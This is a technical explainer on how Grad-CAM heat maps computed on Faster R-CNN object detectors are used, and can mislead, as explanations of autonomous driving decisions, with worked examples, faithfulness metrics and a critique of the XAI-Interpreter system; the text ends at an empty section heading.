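# Grad-CAM heat maps on Faster R-CNN detectors as explanations of autonomous driving decisions

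## What Faster R-CNN and Grad-CAM each compute

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) draws a heat map over an image to show which regions raised a neural network's score for some output. Faster R-CNN is an object detector, a neural network that outputs labelled boxes around the cars, pedestrians and other objects in an image. Some researchers working on self-driving cars run Grad-CAM on the detector and offer the heat map as an explanation of why the car braked or turned.

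Suppose a car brakes when a pedestrian steps out between two parked vans, legs still hidden behind a bonnet. An engineer later opens the camera frame with a heat map laid over it, and the red patch covers the pedestrian's head and shoulders. The heat map comes from the detector alone, so at best it is evidence that the detector found the pedestrian by the head and shoulders, rather than by, say, the gap between the vans, where people often stood in the training photographs. It doesn't show that the car braked because it detected the pedestrian, as the engineer might naturally conclude, since a slowing car further ahead might have been enough.

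### From camera to brakes

The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll et al., 2022) divides automated driving into perception, situation interpretation, planning and control. Perception covers the sensors and the object detector, which identifies and locates objects such as pedestrians and vans. Situation interpretation adds what those objects are doing and might do next, for instance that a pedestrian will probably continue into the lane. The planner then chooses a route and a trajectory, and control turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking.

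In the simplest version of this chain, the planner works from a list of objects and has no access to the image. (Some systems have no separate detector and go from image to action in a single network.) Grad-CAM on the detector explains an entry on the list, but not what happens to that entry afterwards.

### How Faster R-CNN gets from an image to a list of boxes

In *Faster R-CNN*, Ren, He and colleagues (2015) built a two-stage detector, in which one part of the network proposes boxes that might contain an object and another part classifies each box and adjusts its edges. One-stage detectors such as YOLO predict classes and boxes in a single step. According to Wörmann and colleagues, two-stage detectors are more accurate but much slower. Faster R-CNN is old for the field, but *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still lists autonomous driving among its uses.

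The image first goes through the backbone, a convolutional network, which is a stack of layers that slide small learned filters across their input. The backbone outputs a feature map, a coarse grid with one channel of numbers for each filter in the last layer. A high number in a channel means that the filter's pattern is strongly present at that position. The VGG-16 backbone that Ren and colleagues used has 512 channels in its feature map, and one step on the grid corresponds to 16 pixels. An image of 1000 by 600 pixels therefore becomes a grid of roughly 60 by 40 positions with 512 numbers at each, or about 1.2 million numbers. Training determines what each channel responds to, and in the late layers many channels end up responding to parts of objects.

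A small network, the region proposal network, then slides over this grid in windows of 3 by 3 positions. Every position has nine reference boxes, or anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, which makes about 20,000 anchors for the whole image. For each anchor the network outputs an objectness score (object or background, with no class yet) and four numbers that shift and stretch the anchor into a proposal. In the horizontal direction these are

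$$t_x = \frac{x - x_a}{w_a}, \qquad t_w = \log\frac{w}{w_a},$$

where $x$ and $w$ are the centre and width of the proposed box, and $x_a$ and $w_a$ those of the anchor. The vertical pair works the same way. So for an anchor 128 pixels wide, $t_x = 0.25$ moves the centre 32 pixels to the right, and $t_w = -0.69$ halves the width.

Most of these proposals cover the same few objects, so the detector removes overlapping ones by non-maximum suppression. It keeps the box with the highest score, discards every box that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the rest. Overlap is measured as intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Ren and colleagues set the limit at 0.7. About 2,000 proposals remain, and the 300 with the highest scores go on to the second stage.

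The proposal stage contributes to the detector's accuracy. When Ren and colleagues switched off the adjustment of the anchors, mean average precision (the standard accuracy score for detectors) fell from 56.8% to 52.1%. With only 100 proposals per image, picking them at random instead of by objectness cut the score from 55.1% to 44.6%.

The second stage comes from Ross Girshick's *Fast R-CNN* (2015), the predecessor of Faster R-CNN. The proposals vary in size, but the layers that follow need a fixed-size input. Region of interest (RoI) pooling therefore cuts the features under each proposal out of the feature map, divides them into a fixed grid of blocks, often 7 by 7, and keeps only the largest value in each block. It does this separately for each channel. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, illustrates the step with a 2-by-2 grid. On a 4-by-4 patch of features, that grid gives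 four blocks of four numbers each, and a block holding 0, 3, 1 and 7 becomes 7.

RoI pooling treats the coordinates of the box as fixed. Ren and colleagues point out that the usual way of training the two stages jointly ignores gradients with respect to those coordinates. The gradients used for a heat map of the "person" score therefore flow back through the pooled features to the feature map, but not through the part of the network that proposed the box.

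Fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, turn the pooled features into a raw score for each class, a raw score for background, and four numbers per class that further adjust the box. The softmax function converts the raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, a driving detector might have the classes car, truck, bus, person and rider. If it gives our pedestrian's box raw scores of 5 for person, 2 for rider, 1 for background and −1 for each of the three vehicle classes, the softmax probability of a person is 0.93.

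Several of the 300 proposals usually cover the same pedestrian, so a second round of non-maximum suppression, applied within each class, removes the duplicates. The detector then outputs only a short list of entries such as "person, 0.93, left edge at 612, top at 240, right edge at 676, bottom at 400." The list doesn't show which of the 1.2 million features produced the 0.93, and people hope to use Grad-CAM to identify them.

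### How Grad-CAM turns gradients into a heat map

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If raising one number in the feature map by 0.01 raises the raw score for "person" by 0.02, the gradient of that score with respect to that number is 2. Networks are trained with gradients, so standard software can already compute them for an entire feature map in a single backward pass.

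Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, defined their method for image classifiers, networks that give one label to a whole picture and draw no boxes. (Adapting it to a detector takes some extra choices, starting with which box's score to explain.) Write $y^c$ for the raw score of class $c$, before softmax, and $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$ of the feature map. Each channel gets a weight, which is its gradient averaged over all $Z$ positions:

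$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The heat map is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero.

As a toy example, suppose there are two channels on a 2-by-2 grid. Channel 1 responds to leg-like shapes and has an average gradient of 0.3 for "person", and channel 2 responds to road markings and has an average gradient of −0.2.

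| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top left | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Top right | 4 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The heat map is strong at the top right, weak at the bottom right, and blank on the left. Selvaraju and colleagues use a ReLU to remove the negative values because those places probably belong to other classes. They found that maps made without the ReLU located the object less accurately.

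Grad-CAM uses only the average of the four gradients behind the 0.3, so the map would be the same whether all four were 0.3 or one was 1.2 and the others zero. CAM, the older method that Grad-CAM generalises, works only on classifiers that average each channel over the grid and then take a weighted sum of the averages. In those networks the gradient is the same at every position, so averaging it loses nothing. In Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone, the fully connected layers give every position of the pooled grid its own weights, so the gradient can differ between positions. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) criticises exactly this averaging.

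A Grad-CAM heat map has the same resolution as the feature map it is computed from, which is 14 by 14 for the VGG classifier that Selvaraju and colleagues used. Software enlarges the heat map to cover the photograph by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between grid points with weighted averages of the nearest values. This enlargement produces the smooth blobs in published heat maps.

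Grad-CAM maps are usually also rescaled. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which applied Grad-CAM to Faster R-CNN on driving photographs, rescales the values for each detected object so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. A barely detected pedestrian and an obvious one then both have a peak of 1. The colours therefore rank places within one object's map but don't show how strong the detection was.

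Earlier layers have a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues argue that the last convolutional layer is the best compromise. Its channels respond to meaningful things such as parts of objects, and it still retains their locations, which the fully connected layers do not. In the 2019 version of the paper, they add that the maps get progressively worse at earlier layers, where the filters cover less of the image and pick up local detail.

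This coarseness makes small objects on a road hard to localize. At 16 pixels per step, a distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide takes up little more than one column of the grid, so the red will spill onto whatever is next to them when the map is stretched. Each value in a late feature map also depends on an area of the image far larger than the 16-pixel square where it is displayed. For VGG-16, Ren and colleagues put the area behind one 3-by-3 window of the feature map at 228 pixels across. Red on the pedestrian's shoulder could therefore reflect the network's use of pixels from a van beside them.

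### What the original paper claimed about faithfulness and trust

Selvaraju and colleagues claimed that Grad-CAM maps were more faithful to the network than those from earlier methods, and that they helped people trust the right network. They tested faithfulness by occlusion, which means masking a patch of the image and measuring how much the class score changes. Over 2,510 images from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs of everyday objects, the rank correlation between the map and the effect of masking was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM, and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, which traces a modified gradient back to individual pixels.

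Grad-CAM had the highest correlation with masking in the comparison, but 0.254 is still weak, and a map that agrees this loosely could highlight many patches that made no difference. In the version published in 2017, Selvaraju and colleagues reported much better agreement for a network that answers questions about pictures, at 0.60 for Grad-CAM and 0.42 for guided backpropagation. How well Grad-CAM tracks a network seems to depend a good deal on the network and the task, and neither of these networks was a detector.

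In a test of trust, 54 online workers saw explanations from two classifiers, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, for images that both had labelled correctly. The workers rated which classifier seemed more reliable, and their average was +1.27 on a scale where +2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly better. In a separate study, 43 workers looked at a map and said which of two objects in the photograph it depicted. They were right 61.23% of the time, compared with 44.44% for guided backpropagation.

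Both numbers are for Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the output of guided backpropagation to get fine detail such as stripes and ears. The plain, blurry Grad-CAM map had no trust score. Guided backpropagation alone scored +1.00 in the trust study, so most of the effect was present without Grad-CAM.

*Grad-CAM++* (2017), which introduced a modified version of Grad-CAM, used "trust" in an even looser sense. Thirteen people with no background in the field compared pairs of maps for 250 images and picked the one that best described the object. The new maps scored 109.69 to Grad-CAM's 56.08, with the rest judged about even. These scores measure which maps people preferred, and the participants had no way of knowing which parts of the image the network had used.

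I think the most logically convincing use of Grad-CAM in the original paper is the one where somebody acted on the heat map and checked the result.

Researchers trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a balanced test set. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the classifier was relying on gender. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers tested this guess by adding male nurses and female doctors to the training set and retraining the classifier, which raised its accuracy to 90%.

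In another demonstration, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier then gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat still highlighted the right animals. Selvaraju and colleagues count this as robustness, but it also means that a map can highlight an object correctly when the network gives that object a probability of practically zero. In a driving system, the equivalent would be a map that highlights a pedestrian the detector missed.

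### Other things that go by the name of attention

People often call a Grad-CAM overlay an "attention map", which makes it easy to confuse with the attention weights of a transformer. For each element of the input, a transformer calculates a set of weights that add up to 1 and uses them to mix in information from the other elements, so changing the weights changes the output. Grad-CAM computes its map after the network has made a prediction, and the network never uses the map. Grad-CAM works just as well on networks that have no attention mechanism, including the original Faster R-CNN.

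The word "attention" has other uses in this literature. Ren and colleagues call the region proposal network the "attention" of their detector because it selects the boxes for the second stage. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) uses "attention maps" to mean heat maps computed by passing probabilities backwards through a classifier. Liu and colleagues use "human attention maps" to mean records of where people's eyes rested.

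Attention weights are part of the computation, but that doesn't make them a good explanation either. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) cites work on language tasks in which the weights did not reflect the model's reasoning. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) notes that raw weights often don't look sensible to people.

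### Faithfulness, plausibility and how researchers score them

The standard terms for the properties behind those two complaints are faithfulness and plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either one without the other. Suppose a detector finds pedestrians largely by the stripes of zebra crossings. A faithful heat map would highlight the stripes and look broken, while a map that highlighted the pedestrian's body would look fine but hide a dangerous fault. *EvalAttAI* (2023) similarly warns that the more reasonable-looking heat map of an image may misrepresent the features that the model uses.

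Plausibility is fairly easy to measure because people can supply the reference. Zhang and colleagues introduced a common measure, the pointing game, which checks whether the hottest point of the map lies inside a box that a person drew around the object. The hottest point for "person" is a hit if it falls on the pedestrian's shoulder and a miss if it falls on the van. The score is the share of hits. In a variant that also gave credit for blank maps when the object was absent, Selvaraju and colleagues got 70.58% for Grad-CAM and 60.30% for a version of Zhang's method. Liu and colleagues instead correlate the whole heat map with recorded data on where people looked.

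Comparing a heat map with an object's bounding box cannot establish that the map is faithful to the model. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) explains why with a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier relied partly on the road to predict "car", a correct map has to include the road, but a test based on the box around the car will give that map a lower score.

The deletion test evaluates a heat map without human judges. Software removes the image's pixels in order, starting with those the map marks as most important, and records the class probability as it goes. If the map is right, the probability should drop sharply early on. Suppose the score for "person" starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0 as each quarter of the image is removed. The area under that curve is about 0.19. If another map's ordering gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, the area is about 0.54, which is worse.

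The insertion test instead starts from a heavily blurred image and restores pixels, starting with the hottest. If restoring just the head and shoulders raises the "person" score to 0.8, the map is good, and a larger area under the score curve is better. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 classifier, Petsiuk and colleagues report a deletion score of 0.123 and an insertion score of 0.677 for Grad-CAM. Their own method, RISE, which masks the image at random thousands of times and needs no gradients, scored 0.108 and 0.727.

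The inventors of these tests acknowledge that removing parts of a picture makes it look unnatural, which can mislead the classifier. For example, if the insertion test restores an oval patch to a plain grey canvas, the classifier may report a balloon. They therefore start the insertion test from a blurred image. For deletion, they fill the holes with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess what a small blurred patch shows.

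*DeepFaith* (2025) proves that a single ideal explanation, if one exists, would score best on both deletion and insertion, and on eight other faithfulness metrics. Real maps are not ideal, and *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharp, concentrated maps score better on deletion while spread-out maps score better on insertion. It favors deletion because the early steps of that test stay close to a real image. A blurry Grad-CAM map can therefore gain on insertion and lose on deletion for reasons that have little to do with the network.

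A detector has no single class probability for the whole image, so the test must track another number. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020), which extends RISE to detectors as D-RISE, uses the similarity between the original detection and the detections in the damaged image. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) calculates this similarity by multiplying the confidence of each new "person" box by its IoU with the original box and taking the highest result.

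Florez-Zela then found that the deletion score rose and fell with the strength of the detection before any pixels were removed. On 600 pedestrians from two sets of driving video, with a YOLO detector and D-RISE maps, the rank correlation was 0.70 in one dataset and 0.82 in the other. This is mostly because a curve that starts low has little area under it, however poor the map. Weak detections therefore seem to have the most faithful explanations, and these are the detections a safety engineer worries about most. The problem affects comparisons between different detections, such as a clearly visible pedestrian and a half-hidden one, but not comparisons between two maps of the same detection.

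Papers also report deletion results on scales that run in opposite directions. Petsiuk and colleagues, D-RISE and Florez-Zela all plot the score that remains after deletion, so lower is better. Liu and colleagues plot how far the score has dropped, so higher is better. They report a deletion score of 0.741 for Grad-CAM on a large collection of everyday photographs, which is among the better results on their scale. Anyone who compared it with the 0.123 from Petsiuk and colleagues without checking the direction of each scale would conclude that Grad-CAM fails badly on detectors.

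## Computing a heat map for one detected car

An image classifier with five classes outputs five scores, so running Grad-CAM on it only requires picking a class. For a single frame with 300 proposals, a Faster R-CNN with five classes (car, truck, bus, person and rider) computes 1,800 raw class scores, including background, and 6,000 box adjustments. The proposal stage adds roughly 20,000 objectness scores. A heat map explains one of these numbers, and it can look quite different depending on which layer's features the software uses.

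For one detected car, with its raw class score as the number to explain, the procedure is:

```
run the detector on the image, with gradients switched on
d = one detected car from the final list
r = the proposal that d came from
s = raw "car" score of r
A = feature map of the chosen layer
G = gradient of s with respect to every value in A
for each channel k:
    weight[k] = average of G[k] over all positions
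M = sum over k of weight[k] * A[k]
set negative values in M to zero
if M is not all zero: divide M by its maximum
enlarge M to the size of the image
draw M over the image, next to the box and score of d
```

The final list contains probabilities and boxes but no raw scores, so the software has to trace each entry back to its proposal. Detectron2, an object detection library, returns the index of each entry's proposal along with the list.

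### Which number to explain

Most heat maps explain a class score, either before or after softmax. Selvaraju and colleagues used the raw score, before softmax, and added that any differentiable output would work. Liu and colleagues used the probability, which comes after softmax. In terms of the raw scores $y$, the gradient of the probability $p_c$ of class $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A} = p_c(1-p_c)\Big(\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A} - \sum_{j \neq c} q_j \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial A}\Big), \qquad q_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_c}.$$

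Here $q_j$ is class $j$'s share of the probability not assigned to class $c$. For the pedestrian with a "person" probability of 0.93, the remaining 0.07 goes mostly to rider (66%) and background (24%), and the three vehicle classes share the last 10%. A map of the probability therefore shows what raised the "person" score more than it raised the average of the other classes' scores, weighted by $q_j$. The factor in front, 0.065 here, shrinks every gradient equally and cancels when the software divides the map by its maximum.

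The raw-score map and the probability map can highlight different parts of the same person. A head and shoulders probably raise both the "person" and "rider" scores, so they would show up strongly in the raw-score map. The probability map would give more weight to features that distinguish someone on foot from a cyclist.

A raw-score map can also highlight parts of the image that don't affect any probability. If a patch of bright sky raised all six raw scores by 1, the map would highlight the sky, but the probabilities would stay the same because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The probability therefore seems the better target for explaining an entry on the detector's list. However, its gradients get very small for confident detections. At a probability of 0.999999, the factor in front is about one in a million, and rounding errors can become visible once the software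 scales the map back up.

A heat map can also explain the position of one edge of the box. *ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023) computed separate maps for the class score and for each edge. The class maps concentrated on the middle of the object and the edge maps on its outer parts. Edge maps can help with debugging. For two surfboard boxes with a misplaced right edge, the edge maps highlighted a person's leg in one and the sea horizon in the other. A map of the "surfboard" score could easily have missed the leg and the horizon, because it explains the label.

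The ReLU makes the direction of an edge matter, because it keeps only the features that push the number up. The examples from Zhao and Chan come from FCOS, a one-stage detector that measures each edge outwards from a centre point, so a higher number always means a bigger box. Faster R-CNN's second stage instead shifts and stretches the proposal. If the proposal has centre $x_r$ and width $w_r$, the final edges are

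$$\text{left} = x_r + w_r\big(t_x - \tfrac{1}{2}e^{t_w}\big), \qquad \text{right} = x_r + w_r\big(t_x + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{t_w}\big).$$

Raising the left coordinate moves that edge to the right and shrinks the box. To show what made the box bigger, the software must flip the sign for the left and top edges. In a small study by Zhao and Chan, ten people ranked four versions of the edge maps and preferred the one that showed only the features that expand the box. Its average rank was 2.06, compared with 3.01 for the version that showed only the features that shrink it.

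If the proposal put the box's right edge at pixel 670 and the second stage moved it to 676, the map explains only the six-pixel correction, because no gradient reaches the part of the network that proposed 670.

An anchor's objectness score helps explain why the first stage proposed a region, for instance why it put a box on an empty stretch of road. The score isn't specific to any class, so it can't explain why the detector called something a car. Debian's *rpn.py*, the proposal-stage code in that Linux distribution's torchvision package, detaches the objectness scores from the gradient computation before ranking the proposals. An engineer therefore has to take the score directly from the small network that computes it, before this step.

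### Which layer to use

Liu and colleagues used the last convolutional layer of the backbone because they wanted a map of the whole scene, and a later layer would have covered only the inside of each box. But the second stage computes a detection's class score only from the features under its proposal. With a plain backbone such as VGG-16, the gradient is therefore zero at every cell of the feature map outside the proposal, and any heat that Grad-CAM shows there must come from the averaging step.

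Earlier layers of the backbone were also tried. Gradients there cover a larger area, but the features may be less informative. Heat maps from the deeper layers generally matched human gaze better than those from some of the shallower layers.

Many newer versions of Faster R-CNN add a feature pyramid network (FPN) after the backbone. The FPN outputs several feature maps of the same scene at different resolutions, and the detector takes each proposal's features from the map that suits the proposal's size. *Efficient and Concise Explanations for Object Detection with Gaussian-Class Activation Mapping Explainer* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) computed its Faster R-CNN heat maps from the FPN because the FPN's layers are the last in the feature extractor that keep spatial information.

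The finest level typically has one cell for every 4 pixels, so a pedestrian 20 pixels wide spans about five columns, compared with one or two in the last layer of VGG-16. However, detections of nearby and distant cars usually come from different levels, so the blob on a nearby car may be larger and smoother simply because its level has bigger cells. Computing the map from a level that the detection didn't use gives a blank result, because all the gradients there are zero.

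The third option is the 7-by-7 grid of features that comes out of RoI pooling. Each grid belongs to a single proposal, so a map computed from it can't put heat on a car outside that proposal's box. Zhao and Chan used this layer with Faster R-CNN because it's convenient for mapping many detections, since the software can compute all their gradients in one batch.

A heat map from the pooled grid shows nothing around the object, and it can look more precise than it is. The pedestrian's box in the earlier example was 64 pixels wide and 160 pixels tall, which is about 4 columns and 10 rows of VGG-16 features. Pooling converts these to a 7-by-7 grid. Each column of the heat map is then about 9 pixels wide on the photograph, although the underlying features are 16 pixels apart.

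Zhao and Chan compared maps from the backbone, the FPN and the pooled grid, and found that the later layers gave smoother and more concentrated maps. But a 7-by-7 grid stretched over an object will look smooth whatever values the grid contains, so the smoothness is weak evidence that the later layers explain the detector better.

### How gradients get through RoI pooling

RoI pooling sends each block's gradient back only to the cell that held the largest value. If a block holds 0, 3, 1 and 7, and the "person" score has a gradient of 0.5 with respect to the pooled value, the cell with the 7 gets 0.5. The other three get zero because raising the 3 to 6, for example, would not change the pooled value.

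For input cell $i$ and pooled values $v_j$ from one proposal, the rule in *Fast R-CNN* amounts to

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial A_i} = \sum_j \big[\,i = i^*(j)\,\big]\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial v_j},$$

where $i^*(j)$ is the winning cell of block $j$ and the bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The sum is there because blocks can share a cell when the proposal is small, and a cell that wins in two blocks collects both gradients.

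The gradient therefore does not reflect backup evidence. If a lamp post hid whatever produced the 7, the 3 would become the largest value and the pedestrian might still get a decent score, yet the cell with the 3 has a gradient of zero.

For a large object, most cells get no gradient. A nearby car 480 pixels wide and 320 tall covers about 600 cells of VGG-16 features, but RoI pooling keeps only the maximum of each block in a 7-by-7 grid, so at most 49 cells per channel get a gradient. Liu and colleagues saw grid-like patterns in their Faster R-CNN maps and attributed them to this pooling. These patterns should mostly affect methods that keep each cell's gradient, since Grad-CAM averages the gradients across positions. Many current implementations use RoI Align, which averages interpolated values instead of taking a maximum, so the gradient reaches several neighbouring cells.

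The steps that choose between boxes pass no gradient. Ranking the proposals, dropping low scores and removing duplicates all produce a list of which boxes to keep. A tiny change in one score almost never changes that list, so the derivative is zero except where two boxes swap places, where it doesn't exist.

Detectron2 filters boxes by score, removes duplicates within each class, and then selects the final boxes by index. The score of a selected box can still be backpropagated to the features, which is why Grad-CAM works on a detector. But the resulting gradient doesn't show why that box was kept and another was removed.

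Suppose two pedestrians cross side by side with scores of 0.93 and 0.91, and their boxes overlap so much that duplicate removal deletes the second box. The heat map for the first pedestrian would look the same if that box had never existed. Zhao and Chan point out that crowds cause this kind of error, because duplicate removal assumes that heavily overlapping boxes show the same object.

### When the detector misses a pedestrian

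The procedure starts from an entry in the final list of detections, so it can't be used as is for a pedestrian the detector missed. An engineer's options then depend on the stage at which the detector lost the pedestrian.

The pedestrian may have had a proposal with a low "person" score. Detectors commonly discard boxes whose confidence is below a threshold, as Koča (2024) describes in *Explainable Object Detectors for Autonomous Driving*. If the raw scores were 1 for person, 3 for background and −1 for each of the other four classes, the probability of a person would be 0.11, and a threshold of 0.5 would remove the box.

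The network computed the 0.11 score for a person, so an engineer with access to the discarded boxes can make a heat map for it. The map will show the little evidence the detector had for a person. The engineer would need a heat map for the background score to see what made the region look like background.

If the first stage never proposed a box around the pedestrian, the network didn't compute a "person" score for that region. But the second stage can score any rectangle; in *Fast R-CNN*, the proposals were an input to the network, along with the image. The engineer could therefore draw a box by hand and see what score it gets. A high score would suggest that the proposal stage caused the miss, but a heat map of that score would explain a number that the detector never computed on the road. Masking parts of the image is another way to investigate a missed object.

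### Why the map for one car can highlight another

Suppose a row of four cells holds a near car, some road, a far car and more road. Channel 1 responds to cars and channel 2 to road surface. We want to explain the near car's score. The far car lies outside the near car's proposal, so the gradient of that score is zero in the far car's cell.

| | Near car | Road | Far car | Road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
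| Channel 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Gradient for channel 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient for channel 2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Heat map | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

Grad-CAM averages each row of gradients, which gives a weight of 0.8 / 4 = 0.2 for channel 1 and −0.4 / 4 = −0.1 for channel 2, and applies these weights at all four cells. The far car gets a value of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which is 75% of the maximum in a map meant to explain the near car. But with the proposals fixed, changing the 3 to 0 or to 30 would not affect the near car's score.

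If the far car's value in channel 1 were 5, its heat would be 1.0, and the hottest point in the near car's map would be on the wrong car.

The far car's own map could be identical. If its score had gradients of 0.8 and −0.4 at the third cell and zero elsewhere, the averages would still be 0.2 and −0.1, and the heat map would still be 0.8, 0, 0.6, 0. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all the cells, so the weights don't depend on where in the image the gradients came from. This is why people call Grad-CAM class-specific. Zhao and Chan show a photograph where the map for each detected person highlights all the people, and Nguyen and colleagues describe the same behaviour. In the other car's map, multiplying each value by its own gradient instead of the average would leave the far car at zero.

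The heat on the far car is an artefact, but the detector may still have used the far car's pixels. Each cell draws on a patch about 196 pixels across for VGG-16, based on the figure from Ren and colleagues. In this example the far car is only two cells, or 32 pixels, from the near one, so its pixels can affect the value stored at the near car's cell.

A gradient of zero at the far cell therefore means that the near car's score doesn't depend on the features stored there. The pixels there may still affect the score, and testing this requires changing them and running the detector again.

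Nguyen and colleagues reduce the stray heat by multiplying each weighted channel by a bell-shaped mask centred on the detected object. In Faster R-CNN the gradient covers several cells, so they take the cell with the highest gradient as the centre. The mask makes the map look right because it dims the other cars, but it would also dim a distant region that the detector used.

### Scaling, adding and enlarging

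Rescaling hides how strong each detection was. Printing the detection's score and the map's original maximum next to the picture would mostly solve this, and it needs no extra computation.

Adding maps together causes a different problem. Liu and colleagues add up the rescaled maps of all the detected objects in an image. Suppose there are ten cars and one pedestrian. Each car's map has a 1 on that car and 0.75 on the other nine, as in the example, and the pedestrian's map has a 1 on the pedestrian and no heat on the cars. In the sum, every car gets 7.75 and the pedestrian gets 1. On a colour scale that ends at 7.75, the pedestrian is at 13% and may be barely visible. An engineer might wrongly conclude that the detector responded weakly to the pedestrian, when the difference comes from the number of cars.

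Taking the highest value at each place would avoid this. Zhao and Chan do so when they combine the class map and the four edge maps of a single detection. The same rule would show all ten cars and the pedestrian at full brightness, but it wouldn't show which detection the heat at each place belongs to.

Enlarging the map adds heat where the original had none. Halfway between the near car, at 0.8, and the road, at 0, the enlarged map has a value of 0.4, so the road looks warm almost all the way across.

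Small, distant objects can merge for the same reason. If two far-off cars fall in neighbouring cells with values of 0.8 and 0.6, the heat falls gradually from one to the other, leaving no gap. Ren and colleagues resize images so that the shorter side is 600 pixels. In a driving frame of 1280 by 720 pixels, one VGG-16 cell then covers about 19 original pixels, so two cars 10 pixels apart will usually appear as a single blob, even if every gradient is correct.

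Nguyen and colleagues found that their heat maps locate tiny objects poorly. They define a tiny object as one whose box covers at most 0.5% of the image, which in a 640-by-640 image is a square about 45 pixels on a side. With YOLOX, a one-stage detector, the hottest point of their maps fell inside the right box for 98% of all objects but only 15.8% of tiny ones. For D-RISE, which masks the image at random, the figures were 86% and 12.7%. Plain Grad-CAM wasn't in this comparison, but it would probably do worse on tiny objects because it has no mask to keep the heat near the right object.

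## The XAI-Interpreter: heat maps in a simulated car

In *XAI-Interpreter* (XAI stands for explainable AI), Ünal, Öksüz and colleagues (2025) put Grad-CAM and Faster R-CNN inside a complete driving system and offer the heat maps as explanations of what the car does. They work at AVL Türkiye, an automotive engineering company, and built the system in CARLA, a driving simulator that many researchers use.

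The interpreter has two parts. Learned Attention Weights makes heat maps from camera images, and Object-Level Attention gives each nearby vehicle an importance score between 0 and 1.

Ünal and colleagues argue that for people to adopt self-driving cars, the cars must explain their decisions to users as well as make correct ones. The heat maps are supposed to show which objects influenced the system's decisions and by how much, so that developers can audit the system and users have a reason to trust it.

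### Learned Attention Weights

This part runs Faster R-CNN on images from the simulated car's front and rear cameras, then applies Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer. The name is a bit misleading, since neither Faster R-CNN nor Grad-CAM learns attention weights.

Ünal and colleagues don't specify which score a map explains, or whether each detected car gets its own map. "The last convolutional layer" is also ambiguous, because it comes after RoI pooling in some versions of Faster R-CNN with a ResNet backbone and before it in others. Without these details, it's hard to know what a red patch on a particular car means.

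They compared three backbones: ResNet-50, the deeper ResNet-101, and MobileNetV3 Large, a lighter network designed for phones.

| Backbone | Average confidence | Prediction success | Comment by Ünal and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-101 | 99.74% | 98.31% | Delay could be a problem in real time |
| ResNet-50 | 92.85% | 96.42% | Good balance of interpretability and performance |
| MobileNetV3 Large | 69.47% | 87.14% | Less accurate, scattered maps |

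Ünal and colleagues chose ResNet-50 because it was suitable for real-time use and, in their view, highly explainable. But both columns of numbers measure detection, not explainability. Confidence is the probability the detector assigns to its own answer, and prediction success is presumably the share of objects it got right, though they don't define it or give the number of images. A detector could do well on both even if it relied on the stripes of zebra crossings to find pedestrians.

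They also conclude that ResNet-50 balances the accuracy of the maps against speed, but they report no inference times or measurements of the maps' accuracy. They compare the maps only by remarking that MobileNetV3's were less accurate and scattered. The scatter might come from the detector, since a weak detector may actually rely on bits of road and sky all over the frame.

Ünal and colleagues report no deletion or insertion test, and no randomisation test, which checks whether replacing the network's trained weights with random ones changes the map. So there is no evidence yet, for any of the three backbones, that the maps match what the detector used.

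Florez-Zela found that weak detections have an advantage in deletion tests, so a deletion test on these backbones would favour MobileNetV3 unless it corrected for this. Dividing each curve by its starting value would remove most of the advantage.

### Object-Level Attention

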